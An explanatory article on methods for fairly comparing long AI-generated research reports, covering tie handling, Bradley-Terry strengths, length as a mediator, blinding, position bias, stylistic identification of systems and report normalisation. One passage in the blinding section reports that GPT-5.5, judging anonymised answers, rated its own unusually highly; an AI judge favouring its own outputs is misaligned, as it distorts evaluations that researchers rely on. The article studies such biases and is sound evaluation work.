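# Controlling for length and formatting when people compare long AI-generated reports

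## What a comparison of two long reports measures

A deep-research system is an AI program that takes a question, searches the web or a collection of papers, and writes a long report with references. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield et al., 2024) lists four things to check in such a report: whether it contains the requested information, states that information accurately, and cites suitable sources, and whether its parts fit together into a useful form. Checking all four is slow, and open questions seldom have an agreed answer to check against, so researchers often show people two reports on the same question and ask which is better.

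Suppose a city transport office asks two AI systems whether it should replace its diesel buses with battery or hydrogen ones. System A returns 1,500 words of plain prose, and System B returns 4,000 words with an opening summary, cost tables and 60 citations. A reader picks B, but the vote doesn't record why. B may have done better research or just more of it, its tables may have been easier to use, or the reader may have thought 60 citations looked thorough without opening any of them.

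### Votes, win rates and strengths

A pairwise judgement is a rater's choice of the better of two reports on the same question, sometimes with ties allowed. This is a simple task for the rater. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. It uses votes instead of scores because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to follow one grading scheme. There is also some evidence that people compare better than they grade. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote legal work at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers assessed it. When the lawyers compared two versions, they favoured the one meant to be better about 67% of the time. When they scored each version against an expert checklist, the one meant to be better scored higher only 54% of the time,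 where chance would give 50%.

The set-up looks much the same for research reports. The platform *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) shows two reports side by side above four buttons: "Agent A", "Agent B", "Tie", and "Both are bad".

A system's win rate is the share of its pairwise judgements in which raters preferred its report. The rate depends on how the researcher counts ties. Suppose 100 people judge the bus reports: 50 choose B, 30 choose A and 20 call it a tie. B's win rate is 50% if ties count as non-wins, 60% if each counts as half a win, and 62.5% if the researcher excludes them. Published work differs on this. *ReportLogic* (2026), which ranks report writers with an automatic judge, excludes ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) explains that Arena-style ratings code a draw as one half and pull the two systems' ratings towards each other.

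The treatment of ties matters most when the systems are of similar quality, because ties are most common there. In data from Chatbot Arena, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1% among pairs of models with nearly even records, and warned that dropping ties makes two systems look easier to tell apart than they are. The treatment of ties also changes measured agreement between raters. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had two experts rank the reports in each comparison, all on scientific questions. The experts agreed 55% of the time, or 82.9% if a tie from one and a winner from the other counts as half an agreement.

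With three or more systems, a win rate also depends on the opponents a system happened to meet. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a single positive number, its strength, and derives the chance of a win from two strengths:

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{\pi_B}{\pi_B + \pi_A}$$

If B has strength 3 and A has strength 2, B should win 60% of its comparisons with A. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 30 and 20 give the same prediction. The log of B's odds of winning equals B's log-strength minus A's, and statisticians can add terms to that subtraction for length, formatting and other features. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the idea to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 for chess, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who independently rediscovered it in 1952.

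The model assumes that odds multiply. If B beats A at odds of 3 to 2, and A beats a third system C at 2 to 1, then B should beat C at 3 to 1, or 75% of the time, even if nobody ever compared B with C. This lets researchers rank many systems without comparing every pair. It also rules out circles in which readers consistently prefer B to A, A to C and C to B. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, a benchmark of deep-research reports, found circles in only 0.3% of the three-system groups they checked, though their judge for that test was a language model. The standard model does not allow for ties, but *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) cites versions from 1967 and 1970 that do.

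For a given set of match-ups, the basic model uses only the number of wins to estimate a system's strength. It does not account for why raters voted as they did. If half of B's voters chose it for its tables, B's estimated strength rises by the same amount as if they had chosen it for better evidence.

### Why length is a hard case

A confound is a feature, such as length, that differs between systems and affects people's preferences independently of the quality the study is meant to measure. Statisticians use the term more strictly. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) describe the traditional notion as a variable that is fixed before the exposure and associated with both the exposure and the outcome. For example, a patient's age can affect both which drug a doctor prescribes and how well the patient recovers. In a comparison of reports, the exposure is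 the system that writes the report. Question difficulty would be a confounder in the strict sense if one system had received easier questions, and giving both systems the same question removes it.

The system determines a report's length, which in turn affects the reader's vote, so length is a mediator. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) call it an undesirable mediator in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, their work on an automatic judge. Adjusting for a patient's age in a drug trial removes a distortion and leaves the drug's effect intact, whereas adjusting for length removes part of what the system did. Whether that part should be removed depends on why the report is long.

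System B may have written more because it found more, such as maintenance records from six cities where A found records from two. Or B may have padded its report by restating the question, explaining what a bus depot is and giving every conclusion twice. The extra length reflects quality only in the first case, though padding can make a report look just as thorough. A real report of 4,000 words probably contains both extra findings and padding.

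*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality of an answer into "desirability", which covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which tends to grow with length. Pasting the same answer three times adds words but no information, and GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the tripled answer less than half the time. When the researchers asked for more detailed answers, those won more often than the originals. Because the judge was a model, the result is only weak evidence of how people vote, but the distinction between more words and more information applies to human readers as well. Padding that reads like a finding is also much harder to catch than tripled text, which is about the crudest padding there is.

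Length and quality are also hard to separate in human studies. In Yang and colleagues' legal data, the work that was meant to be better was also usually longer. They decline to call the lawyers' preference for length simply a bias, since edge cases and careful reasoning may take more words. On medical questions, by contrast, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that winning answers were longer than losing ones even where they were no better on safety.

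The content a system chooses affects preference directly when a reader values what the report establishes. Content also affects preference through length, because six cities take more words than two, and through formatting, because costs for five types of bus fit naturally into a table. A system can also affect length and formatting independently of content. It may write 4,000 words on any subject, with bold headings and a summary, because its developers trained or instructed it to. Length affects formatting too, since a long text needs headings where a short one can do without. The reader's vote combines all these effects. A researcher cannot tell from a word count how many of B's words came from covering six cities and how many from its training or instructions, and holding length equal removes the effect of length from both sources.

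### Three questions, and what each control does to them

Researchers can put at least three different questions to the bus reports.

One question is which report readers prefer as delivered. The transport office wants to know this if it is choosing a subscription. It will receive B's summary and tables every time, and its staff will have to read the padding, so all of these belong in the comparison. Readers should therefore compare the native version of each report, exactly as its system produced it.

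Another question is which report has the better content when presentation is equal. A developer choosing between two search methods cares about this, and would show raters normalised versions of both reports in a common format. B keeps its 4,000 words and its extra cities but loses its visual advantage. Even then there may be no single answer. Wu and colleagues describe two reports on Japan's elderly consumer market. One gives long-term estimates and tests how sensitive they are, and the other examines groups of consumers and business opportunities. Both do the task, and which is better depends on what the reader needs.

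The remaining question is which system would win at equal length, which matters to an official whose briefing has to fit on three pages. The question must specify the length, because the winner could change with it. At 1,500 words B has to drop most of its cities, while at 4,000 A may run out of relevant material. In causal terms, the answer is a controlled direct effect, which *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) defines as the change in outcome from switching the cause while the mediator (here, length) stays at a chosen level.

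Suppose report B found more than report A, but is also padded and attractively laid out. Of 100 readers, 65 might prefer B as delivered. If both reports were in the same plain format, perhaps 55 would. If both systems had to answer in 1,500 words, B might lose with 45 votes. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with each other, and the 45 is no more the "true" result than the 65.

A control that serves one question can therefore damage another:

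| Control | Preferred as delivered | Better content, equal presentation | Winner at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the systems' names | Suits it, unless reputation is part of the product | Suits it | Suits it |
| One layout for both reports | Spoils it: readers no longer see the real product | Needed | Helps, but leaves length alone |
| The same word limit for both systems | Spoils it, unless users would set that limit too | Can spoil it: B must leave out findings | Needed |
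| Subtracting the effect of length statistically | Spoils it | Can spoil it: findings go out with the padding | Suits it, if the lengths overlap |

The condition in the last cell is easy to miss. If A never writes more than 2,000 words and B never fewer than 3,000, the data contain no votes between reports of the same length, so the estimate is an extrapolation. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this objection to the length-adjusted scores of AlpacaEval, the automatic benchmark that Dubois and colleagues worked on. It suggests asking models for shorter or longer answers where the lengths don't overlap.

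Converting reports to a common layout can put some of them at a disadvantage. Hwang and colleagues converted every report to one format so that no system would gain from its style. Their experts then tended to rank reports from one system, Elicit, lower than the automatic scores did, and the researchers suspect that the reformatting was partly responsible. If so, the conversion hurt Elicit's reports because they were designed for a different layout.

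Instructions to raters also change the question they are answering, though less visibly. The protocol in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) warns annotators that longer reports and more citations are not automatically better, and that headings and bold text should count only where they improve coherence or fit the request. For their overall rankings, Hwang and colleagues told experts to follow their own preference. Both approaches are reasonable, but the warnings push raters towards judging content, while the open instruction lets them reward anything they like. Win rates from two studies with different instructions may therefore not be comparable, even if the raters face the same choice.

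### Why long reports are harder to compare than chat answers

Researchers developed most of these methods on short answers. The average response in the Chatbot Arena data of January 2024 was 269 tokens, or roughly 200 words. The two bus reports total 5,500 words, which would take a rater 22 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, before checking any sources. Hwang and colleagues hired experts, who took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports. The experts took 90 minutes when they also had to flag irrelevant passages, judge coverage and check five to eight central claims per report against the evidence. Even then, they checked only a small sample of the claims in a long report. Checking all 60 of B's citations would take two hours at two minutes a source.

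Few raters will spend that long, and those short of time have to rely on quicker cues. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study needed a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, against 4.73 for a checklist score, but the researchers acknowledge that some of the time saved may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer text. Careful reading does not guarantee agreement, as the 55% figure shows. Agreement on *Deep Research Comparator* was also fairly low. Its developers attribute this to the small number of shared questions and to three systems performing at similar levels.

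Layout gives raters another shortcut, and it can vary more between two long reports than between two 200-word chat answers, which might differ by a bulleted list or some bold type. One report may have a summary, a table of contents, a dozen tables and an appendix that the other lacks, and the two may cite sources differently. A rater sees most of this before reading a sentence.

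## Hiding which system wrote each report and shuffling the order

A system's name is the easiest cue to remove. Someone in the transport office who already pays for System B, or has read that it is the best on the market, may let that influence their vote. Blinding means keeping raters, and where possible analysts, from knowing which system wrote which report. The work is mostly clerical, but the name can appear in places other than the first page.

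### Preparing the reports

Some reports mention their maker in a header, a closing disclaimer or a remark about how the system searched. A search for company and product names will find most of these mentions, but someone still has to check each match, since a report about the AI industry may need to mention OpenAI. The file name can also reveal the system. So can the properties of a PDF or Word file, which often record an author and the program that produced the file. Links sometimes contain a tracking tag that names the system. It is safer to build a new file from the cleaned text than to edit the original, where some of this information may remain.

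Each report then gets a neutral label such as "Report 1", because labels like "baseline" and "new" would reveal which report the researchers expect to win. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels for each question. If B were always Report 1, a rater who liked Report 1 on buses would expect to like it on bridges, and after ten questions the label itself would influence the ratings. The researcher stores the record of which system has which label where neither the raters nor the people collecting the votes can see it.

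Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) took most of these steps with long documents in *Deep Academic Survey*. They built a system called DAS that writes academic surveys, and three outside evaluators ranked its manuscripts against those of two other programs, Naive RAG and AutoSurvey. The researchers removed method names and file identifiers from the complete PDFs, labelled the manuscripts A, B and C, varied the labels from topic to topic, stored the key separately and shuffled the topics. By majority vote, DAS's manuscript beat Naive RAG's on 27 of the 30 topics and AutoSurvey's on 19 of the 21 topics that AutoSurvey could cover.

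The manuscripts were still easy to tell apart. AutoSurvey's averaged 112 pages, DAS's 47 and Naive RAG's 14. After a few topics, an evaluator could work out that the longest one always came from the same program and carry an opinion of it to the next topic. Changing the labels can't prevent this. Giving each evaluator only a few topics would help, but the study would then need more evaluators. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divided 669 anonymous, shuffled reports from three systems among nine experts. Each expert still had about 74 reports, which is probably enough to learn what each system's reports look like.

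### Left, right and the order of questions

Some raters have a position bias, meaning they favour whichever report they see first or whichever is on a particular side of the screen. Suppose A and B are equally good, and raters choose the report on the left 55% of the time. If the software puts B on the left in 180 of 200 comparisons, B wins 99 of those and 9 of the other 20. That gives B 108 votes, or 54%, a small apparent lead that comes only from its position. If B is on the left in exactly 100 comparisons, it wins 55 of those and 45 of the other 100, or 50% overall.

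Tossing a coin for each comparison gets close to this balance. With 200 tosses, B will usually be on the left between 43% and 57% of the time, which moves its win rate by less than one percentage point. Putting B on the left in exactly half the comparisons removes this effect, and doing so within each question is better still.

Some noise remains after balancing. If one vote in ten went to the left side regardless of the reports and the other nine depended on the reports, a researcher would see a 55% lean to the left. Those side-based votes stay in the data after balancing, so if 60% of the votes based on the reports favour B, the balanced win rate is 59%. Results also vary by chance. With 200 votes between equal systems, about one balanced study in three would give a win rate more than 3.5 points away from 50%. Only more votes will reduce that variation.

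The 55% is a made-up figure, but a study can measure its own position bias. If each system's reports appear on the left as often as on the right, the left-hand report should win half the votes that aren't ties, and any large departure from half is position bias.

A stricter check is to show the same rater the same pair again with the sides swapped. Somani (2026) did this in *PriorProof*, where four topology specialists judged which of two mathematical proofs took the less standard route. Their packet had 100 comparisons of 76 different pairs. Twelve pairs appeared three times, and 10 of those had their sides swapped at least once. Three raters chose the same proof all three times for 11, 11 and 9 of the 12 repeated pairs. The fourth did so for only 4, and spent about seven seconds per comparison instead of the intended 90 to 120.

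A rater who tossed a coin would be fully consistent on 3 of the 12 pairs on average. One who always chose the left would be consistent on exactly 2, the pairs whose sides never changed. Somani acknowledges that these scores are too close to tell the two raters apart. Counting left-hand choices would distinguish them, since the coin-tosser would pick the left only about half the time.

Repeating a comparison takes a lot of time when the documents are long. Each repeat of the bus comparison adds another 22 minutes of reading. The rater may also remember the first choice and repeat it, which would make them look more consistent than they are. A study of long reports may have time for only one or two repeated pairs, placed far apart.

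The questions need shuffling too. Raters get tired, speed up and change their standards as they see more reports. If every rater gets the same question last, it always gets their worst attention, and a system that is strong on that question loses some of its advantage. A separate random order for each rater spreads the effects of fatigue across all the questions.

### What raters and analysts should not know

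Raters shouldn't know which result the researchers hope for. If the researchers invite them to help test "our new report writer", raters learn that one of the two reports came from the researchers' own system, and they may look for reasons to like it out of politeness. The researchers can truthfully say that the study compares reports and explain the rest afterwards.

The analyst's choices can also change the result. The treatment of ties alone can shift B's win rate by more than ten points. An analyst who knows which column is B, and wants B to win, may find the method that favors B the most convincing. The data should therefore label the systems only as 1 and 2, and the analyst should not learn which is which until they have settled the treatment of ties, the main test and the rules for excluding raters.

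It is easy to forget to set rules for excluding raters before a study begins. Somani first calculated the results with all four raters and only later chose the consistency check as the reason to exclude one. That rater spent seven seconds per comparison, so the decision looks reasonable, but a rule written in advance would have removed any doubt.

### A blinded study of clinical answers

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applied many of these steps on a larger scale. Its benchmark, Real-POCQi, contains 620 questions that doctors asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, during one week in June 2026. 149 practising US physicians made 1,156 comparisons between answers from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each physician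 received questions from their own specialty.

For each question, the software picked two systems at random, hid their names, randomly assigned them to Answer A and Answer B, and displayed both answers in the same format. It picked OpenEvidence more often than the others to measure it more precisely, and the analysis reweighted the pairings to correct for this. The physicians compared the answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability (how easy an answer is to check) and completeness. The statistician set the analysis in advance and worked with coded system names.

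Citations could reveal which system wrote an answer, because systems differ in what they cite and how they cite it. Feng and colleagues therefore split the physicians at random, two to one. The main results come from the 100 who saw only the text of the answers, while another 49 also saw the citations.

The study reports each system's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. Among the text-only physicians, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points on accuracy, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Ties were common. Against GPT-5.5, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of the accuracy comparisons and lost 14.7%, and physicians called the rest about equal. OpenEvidence also led on the other four measures. Its largest lead, +38.8, was for source quality, although these physicians saw no citations and could judge only by the sources mentioned in the prose.

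OpenEvidence's lead was larger among physicians who saw citations. They gave it a lead of +35.7 on accuracy and +59.7 on verifiability, compared with +26.2 on verifiability among those who didn't see citations. The citations may have given physicians a good reason to prefer OpenEvidence, or helped some of them recognise it. Comparing the two groups can't separate these explanations, but it does show that OpenEvidence's lead didn't depend on visible citations.

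Feng and colleagues also compared results by whether a system's answer was the longer or shorter of the two. Claude, Gemini and OpenEvidence wrote answers of similar length, while GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons. The table gives the win differences in percentage points.

| System | Accuracy, when longer | Accuracy, when shorter | Completeness, when longer | Completeness, when shorter |
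|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 | +54.6 | +12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 | +16.1 | −39.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | −25.5 | +18.4 | −37.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | −23.2 | +29.2 | −41.4 |

The researchers conclude that accuracy and completeness were the measures most sensitive to length, because every system had a positive score on both when its answer was longer. They call source quality the least sensitive. Their appendix only partly supports this. The average gap between longer and shorter answers was largest for completeness, at 56 points, but source quality came second at 33 and accuracy fourth at 26. Two of the four systems also had negative scores on source quality when their answers were shorter and positive scores when they were longer. The safest interpretation is that longer answers were rated higher on every measure, and most of all on completeness,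 where they may well deserve it. OpenEvidence kept its lead even when its answer was shorter. GPT-5.5's last place is harder to interpret, since it rarely had the longer answer.

About half of the physicians had an OpenEvidence account. Account holders gave the tool +33.8 on accuracy, and the others gave it +22.6. Account holders may have recognised the answers, or they may like that way of answering, which could be why they use the tool. Familiarity can't explain the whole result, because OpenEvidence also led on all five measures among physicians without an account.

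Blinding the physicians did not address OpenEvidence's role in the study. The company helped plan the data collection, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part, and the questions came from its own users. None of the study's authors is affiliated with the company, and they have published the questions, answers and ratings. Still, doctors may bring OpenEvidence the kinds of question it handles well. Its accuracy lead fell to +14.1 on 187 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark whose questions did not come from OpenEvidence's users.

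The answers were also much shorter than research reports. The median comparison took 127 seconds, a small fraction of the time that Hwang and colleagues' experts spent on full reports. Someone reading a long report has far more time to notice a system's habits.

### Recognising a system by its wording

A report's prose can still reveal which system wrote it after every name is removed, because language models have recognisable ways of writing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models, trained a classifier on most of them and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3%. It fell only to 93.0% when the researchers limited answers to one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they instead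 asked for plain text.

Word choice reveals much of what identifies the system. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) reports 88.9% accuracy on the same five-model task after shuffling the words of each answer, and 73.1% from formatting marks alone. Giving all the reports a common layout therefore removes one clue but leaves a stronger one, the wording. Having another model rewrite the reports would not solve the problem either. Sun and colleagues still got more than 90% accuracy after rephrasing, and a rewrite might change what the report claims.

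More recent models can do this without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave AI models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right company for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35.1% of texts from eight other developers, and it seldom identified the exact model. The detectors cited GPT's hedging and its omission of the comma before "and" in lists, Claude's spaces around dashes, and Gemini's heavy use of adjectives. An editor can standardise the commas and dashes, but removing the hedging would overstate the report's original claims.

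Identification is harder when a model has only polished somebody else's text. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports about 60% accuracy in identifying which of four model families polished a scientific abstract. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) says that researchers know less about how well identification works as models become more similar and cues disappear.

All of these detectors are programs, so their scores show what clues the text contains but are weak evidence of whether people notice them. A rater hasn't studied 10,000 labelled answers from each model, but someone who uses one chatbot every day may find its reports familiar without being able to say why.

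### Testing whether the blinding worked

Researchers can test the blinding directly by asking raters which system they think wrote a report, with "don't know" as an option, and comparing the answers with chance. The question should come after all the votes, since asking earlier would prompt raters to look for clues. If raters choose from four named systems, random guessing gives 25% correct, so a score of 40% from a large group would be a warning even though most guesses were wrong.

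Clinical trials have the same problem when patients try to guess whether they received the drug or the placebo. In 2004 the statistician Heejung Bang and two colleagues proposed an index that researchers calculate separately for each group:

$$BI = \frac{\text{correct guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all answers, including "don't know"}}$$

The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if correct and wrong guesses cancel out, and −1 if everyone guesses wrongly. Suppose 100 people each read one bus report, half of them A's and half B's, and then say which system wrote it:

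| Report read | Guessed A | Guessed B | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 12 | 22 | 16 | −0.20 |
| B's | 10 | 24 | 16 | +0.28 |

The +0.28 reflects a tendency to guess B whichever report people had read, perhaps because B is better known, and not a failure of blinding. The row above it shows that people who had A's report guessed B almost as often as people who had B's. If readers could tell the two apart, both numbers would be clearly above zero. A rater who sees both reports can answer the simpler question of which one came from B, and the same formula then gives one index for the pair.

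In *MedCaseAgent*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked 32 clinicians which of two long documents a language model had generated and which was better. The documents were case reports, which are articles about unusual patients. Each clinician saw five pairs, with a report by the MedCaseAgent system and the published report on the same patient in random order. The clinicians preferred MedCaseAgent's report more often, and 26 of the 32 correctly identified the generated report in no more than three of their five pairs.

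That is the result expected from coin-tossing. Five tosses can fall in 32 equally likely ways, and 26 of them contain three heads or fewer, so if 32 people each tossed a coin five times, the expected number with three heads or fewer would also be 26. Chu and colleagues report this chance figure as 81.25% and conclude that most of the clinicians could not consistently tell the reports apart.

The count leaves out detail, however, because it groups clinicians who made no correct guesses with those who made three. It is consistent with anywhere from 24 to 108 correct guesses out of 160, or an index between −0.70 and +0.35. If clinicians had a modest ability to spot the generated report and were right 55% of the time, we would still expect about 24 of the 32 to score three or less, and a study this small can't reliably distinguish 24 from 26. The total number of correct guesses would be more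 informative.

When Chu and colleagues gave four language models a similar test, the models identified MedCaseAgent's report 63.9% of the time, so the text did contain clues to authorship. The clinicians' task also differed from that of raters comparing two AI systems. The clinicians were distinguishing a machine from human authors, and they knew from the authorship question that one report in every pair was machine-written, which may have affected which report they judged better.

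So a failed guess means that raters didn't knowingly identify the source often enough for the study to detect it. They may still have favoured a style they were used to. Feng and colleagues' study contains a hint of this from automatic judges. When the three general-purpose models judged the same answers with the names hidden, GPT-5.5 still rated its own answers unusually highly. It may have recognised them or favoured the kind of answer it would write.

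A correct guess doesn't prove bias either, because a rater can recognise a report and still judge it fairly. A researcher could look for an effect of recognition by comparing B's win rate among raters who identified B with its win rate among those who didn't. But some raters will have guessed B because they thought the report was good and B has a good reputation. If B's reports are better, those raters will be right, and votes they cast because of quality will look like an effect of recognition. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking each rater, before showing any reports, which systems they already use. Feng and colleagues could compare account holders with other physicians this way because account status didn't depend on the answers the physicians were about to read.

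## Making titles, appendices, citation markers and layout uniform

Removing a system's name from a report leaves most of the presentation unchanged. System B's bus report, for example, still has its opening summary, tables and 60 citations. Normalising gives both reports the same kind of title, citation style and layout. Each change removes a cue, but it may also remove something the reader needed.

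### Element by element

A researcher can keep each part of a report, remove it, convert it to a common form, or add it to the reports that lack it. The table lists the most practical choices.

| Element | What it can reveal | Practical choice | What the change can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and subtitle | A habit of slogans or colons | Convert: use the user's question on both reports | A title that states the main finding |
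| Date and byline | The maker, the running time, the number of sources | Remove, and run both systems on the same day | A sign of how current the report is |
| Opening summary | Whether the system writes one by default | Keep, or ask both systems for one in advance | The system's own choice of what matters most |
| Headings | Section names that recur in every report | Convert to one style and depth | Part of the route through a long text |
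| Bold and lists | Habits of emphasis | Remove bold, convert lists to one style | The ranking of points by importance |
| Tables and figures | Which systems can produce them | Keep, in one style | Colour, interactive features, labels that don't fit |
| Citation markers | The design of a particular product | Convert to one style | The exact claim or passage a source supports |
| Reference list | The number and type of sources | Convert to one order and format | Notes on why the system chose a source |
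| Appendices | Search logs and other signs of effort | Remove from both, or supply separately | Methods and data that help a reader check the work |
| Closing offers of help | That the report came from a chat product | Remove | Sometimes an admission that something is missing |

Adding an element to a report is the riskiest option. If B opens with a summary and A doesn't, someone could write one for A, but raters would then judge A partly on text its system didn't write. The new summary might be clearer than the rest of A, or misstate its conclusion. Removing B's summary is unfair to B, because deciding what to put first is part of writing a report. It is better to tell both systems from the start to include a summary of, say, 150 words.

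Normalising references should change their format but not their content. If an editor fills in a missing author or repairs a dead link, raters will credit the system for the editor's work. A reference with no date in the native version should stay undated in the normalised version.

Moving citation markers can change which claims a source appears to support. Suppose a sentence in report B cites one study for the claim that battery buses are cheaper to run and another for the claim that they lose range in winter. If both markers are moved to the end of the sentence, each study appears to support both claims. Numbered markers also show how many sources a report has, since the highest number is usually the total.

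In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) had six reviewers compare answers from MARO, a system that answers questions from Korean policy reports, with those from a simpler system. The reviewers saw the question, a reference answer, the relevant passages and the two answers under random labels, but not the systems' names or the number of sources behind each answer. On a scale from 0 to 2, they rated MARO 0.367 points higher for completeness and 0.313 points lower for readability. Seeing a larger source count can't explain the higher completeness score, because the counts were hidden.

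The same study has some evidence on appendices, but only from a language model judge. The model graded the same 100 answers with and without a log of MARO checking its own claims. The correctness score was the same both times for 95 answers and higher with the log for the other five. Five answers are weak evidence, and people may react differently, but a long methods appendix could plausibly raise human readers' scores too.

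The evidence on titles also comes largely from automatic judges. In *TitleTrap*, Du (2025) generated 100 research abstracts and gave each one three titles: a branded title with a coined name and a colon, a plain description, and a question. When choosing the best title for each abstract, GPT-4o picked the branded one 99% of the time and Claude 100%. Without the abstracts, they picked it 66% and 73% of the time and chose the question in nearly all other cases. Neither model chose the plain title more than 1% of the time. The branded title was option A, the plain one B and the question C, so if that order never changed, a preference for the first option could account for part of the result.

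Du tested no human reviewers but does cite indirect evidence from humans. In a 2011 study, Hamid Jamali and Mahsa Nikzad found that articles with question titles had more downloads and fewer citations. Those articles differed in content as well as title, so the study can't show whether a title changes how people judge the same text. A researcher can easily avoid the problem by printing the user's question at the top of both reports.

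### One passage in two versions

Suppose B's native report on buses begins like this (the figures and sources are invented):

> **Charging Ahead: Your Roadmap to Cleaner Buses**
> *Deep research report, 60 sources, 3 June 2026*
>
> **Key takeaways**
> - **Battery wins on cost:** about 18% cheaper per km than hydrogen on routes under 250 km (Li 2025; Moreno 2024)
> - **Watch the winter:** range may fall by up to 30% below −10 °C (Hansen 2025)
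>
> Would you like me to turn this into a budget for your fleet?

A careful normalised version might read:

> **Should the city replace its diesel buses with battery or hydrogen ones?**
>
> **Summary**
>
> Battery buses are about 18% cheaper per km than hydrogen buses on routes under 250 km (sources 1 and 2). Their range may fall by up to 30% below −10 °C (source 3).

The edit removed the slogan, the source count and the closing offer, and A's report would carry the same title and "Summary" heading. The bold phrases are harder. "Watch the winter" adds little to the sentence after it, but "Battery wins on cost" is a general conclusion, and the normalised passage limits the advantage to shorter routes. If the full report supports the general conclusion, the editor should keep it as a sentence. Otherwise, the native version overstated the conclusion, and the edit has corrected it without flagging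 the change.

A less careful rewrite could be easier to read:

> Battery buses are 18% cheaper than hydrogen buses, although cold weather reduces their range by 30%.

This version drops the sources, the limit on route length, the temperature and the words "about", "may" and "up to". It changes a possible loss of range in severe cold into a definite loss in any cold weather.

### Four ways to convert a report

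The simplest technique is to ask every system for the same format at the start, for instance plain text with a summary, numbered sources and no more than three tables. This avoids the distortion that editing the reports afterward could introduce. However, the instruction may change the research as well as the layout, because a system that can't use a table has less reason to collect the same figures for every type of bus. Systems also differ in how well they follow such instructions. If A keeps to the limit and B includes six tables, the researcher has to edit B's report, discard it or accept the difference.

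Fixed rules can convert a report's markup without changing its wording. A program can give all headings one style, remove bold type and renumber the citations the same way every time. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of how language models handle a Polish legal exam, used this kind of conversion before automatic grading. The study put every answer into Markdown, which marks headings and lists with ordinary keyboard characters, and removed extraneous metadata.

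The same formatting rules can change some texts more than others. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used one set of rules to simplify special characters and markup. The rules changed 46.2% of the abstracts that language models had rewritten, but only 17.1% of the human-written ones. One rule replaced superscript and subscript digits with ordinary digits, which is harmless in CO₂ but turns 10⁶ km into 106 km. That error may hardly matter to software that looks for signs of AI writing, as in that study, but it would be serious in a report for human readers.

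Fixed rules can also cause problems with tables. If one heading spans three columns, a simple converter may attach it to the first column and leave the other two unlabelled. All the numbers remain, but the reader can no longer tell what the numbers in those two columns describe.

A shared template goes further and puts every report's content under the same headings, such as "Summary", "Findings", "Evidence" and "Limitations". This fails when the content doesn't fit the headings. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose draft reports combine literature reviews with statistical summaries and hypotheses about biological mechanisms. A template for ordinary literature reviews would have no obvious place for the statistics or the hypotheses. A template can also leave a report with an empty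 heading. A report that discusses the limits of each finding as it goes along would have nothing left to put under "Limitations", and raters might conclude that it had ignored them.

Having a language model rewrite each report is the most flexible technique and the hardest to control. The model can turn tables into sentences, even out the tone and handle layouts that fixed rules don't cover, but it can also leave obvious traces. Some of the rewritten abstracts in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* opened with "Here is a rewritten version:" or ended with a word count. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) reports leftovers such as "[Your Name]" in rewrites that people were comparing for style. These could have influenced people's choices, so the researchers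 also calculated the results without the affected items, and their own method still came out ahead.

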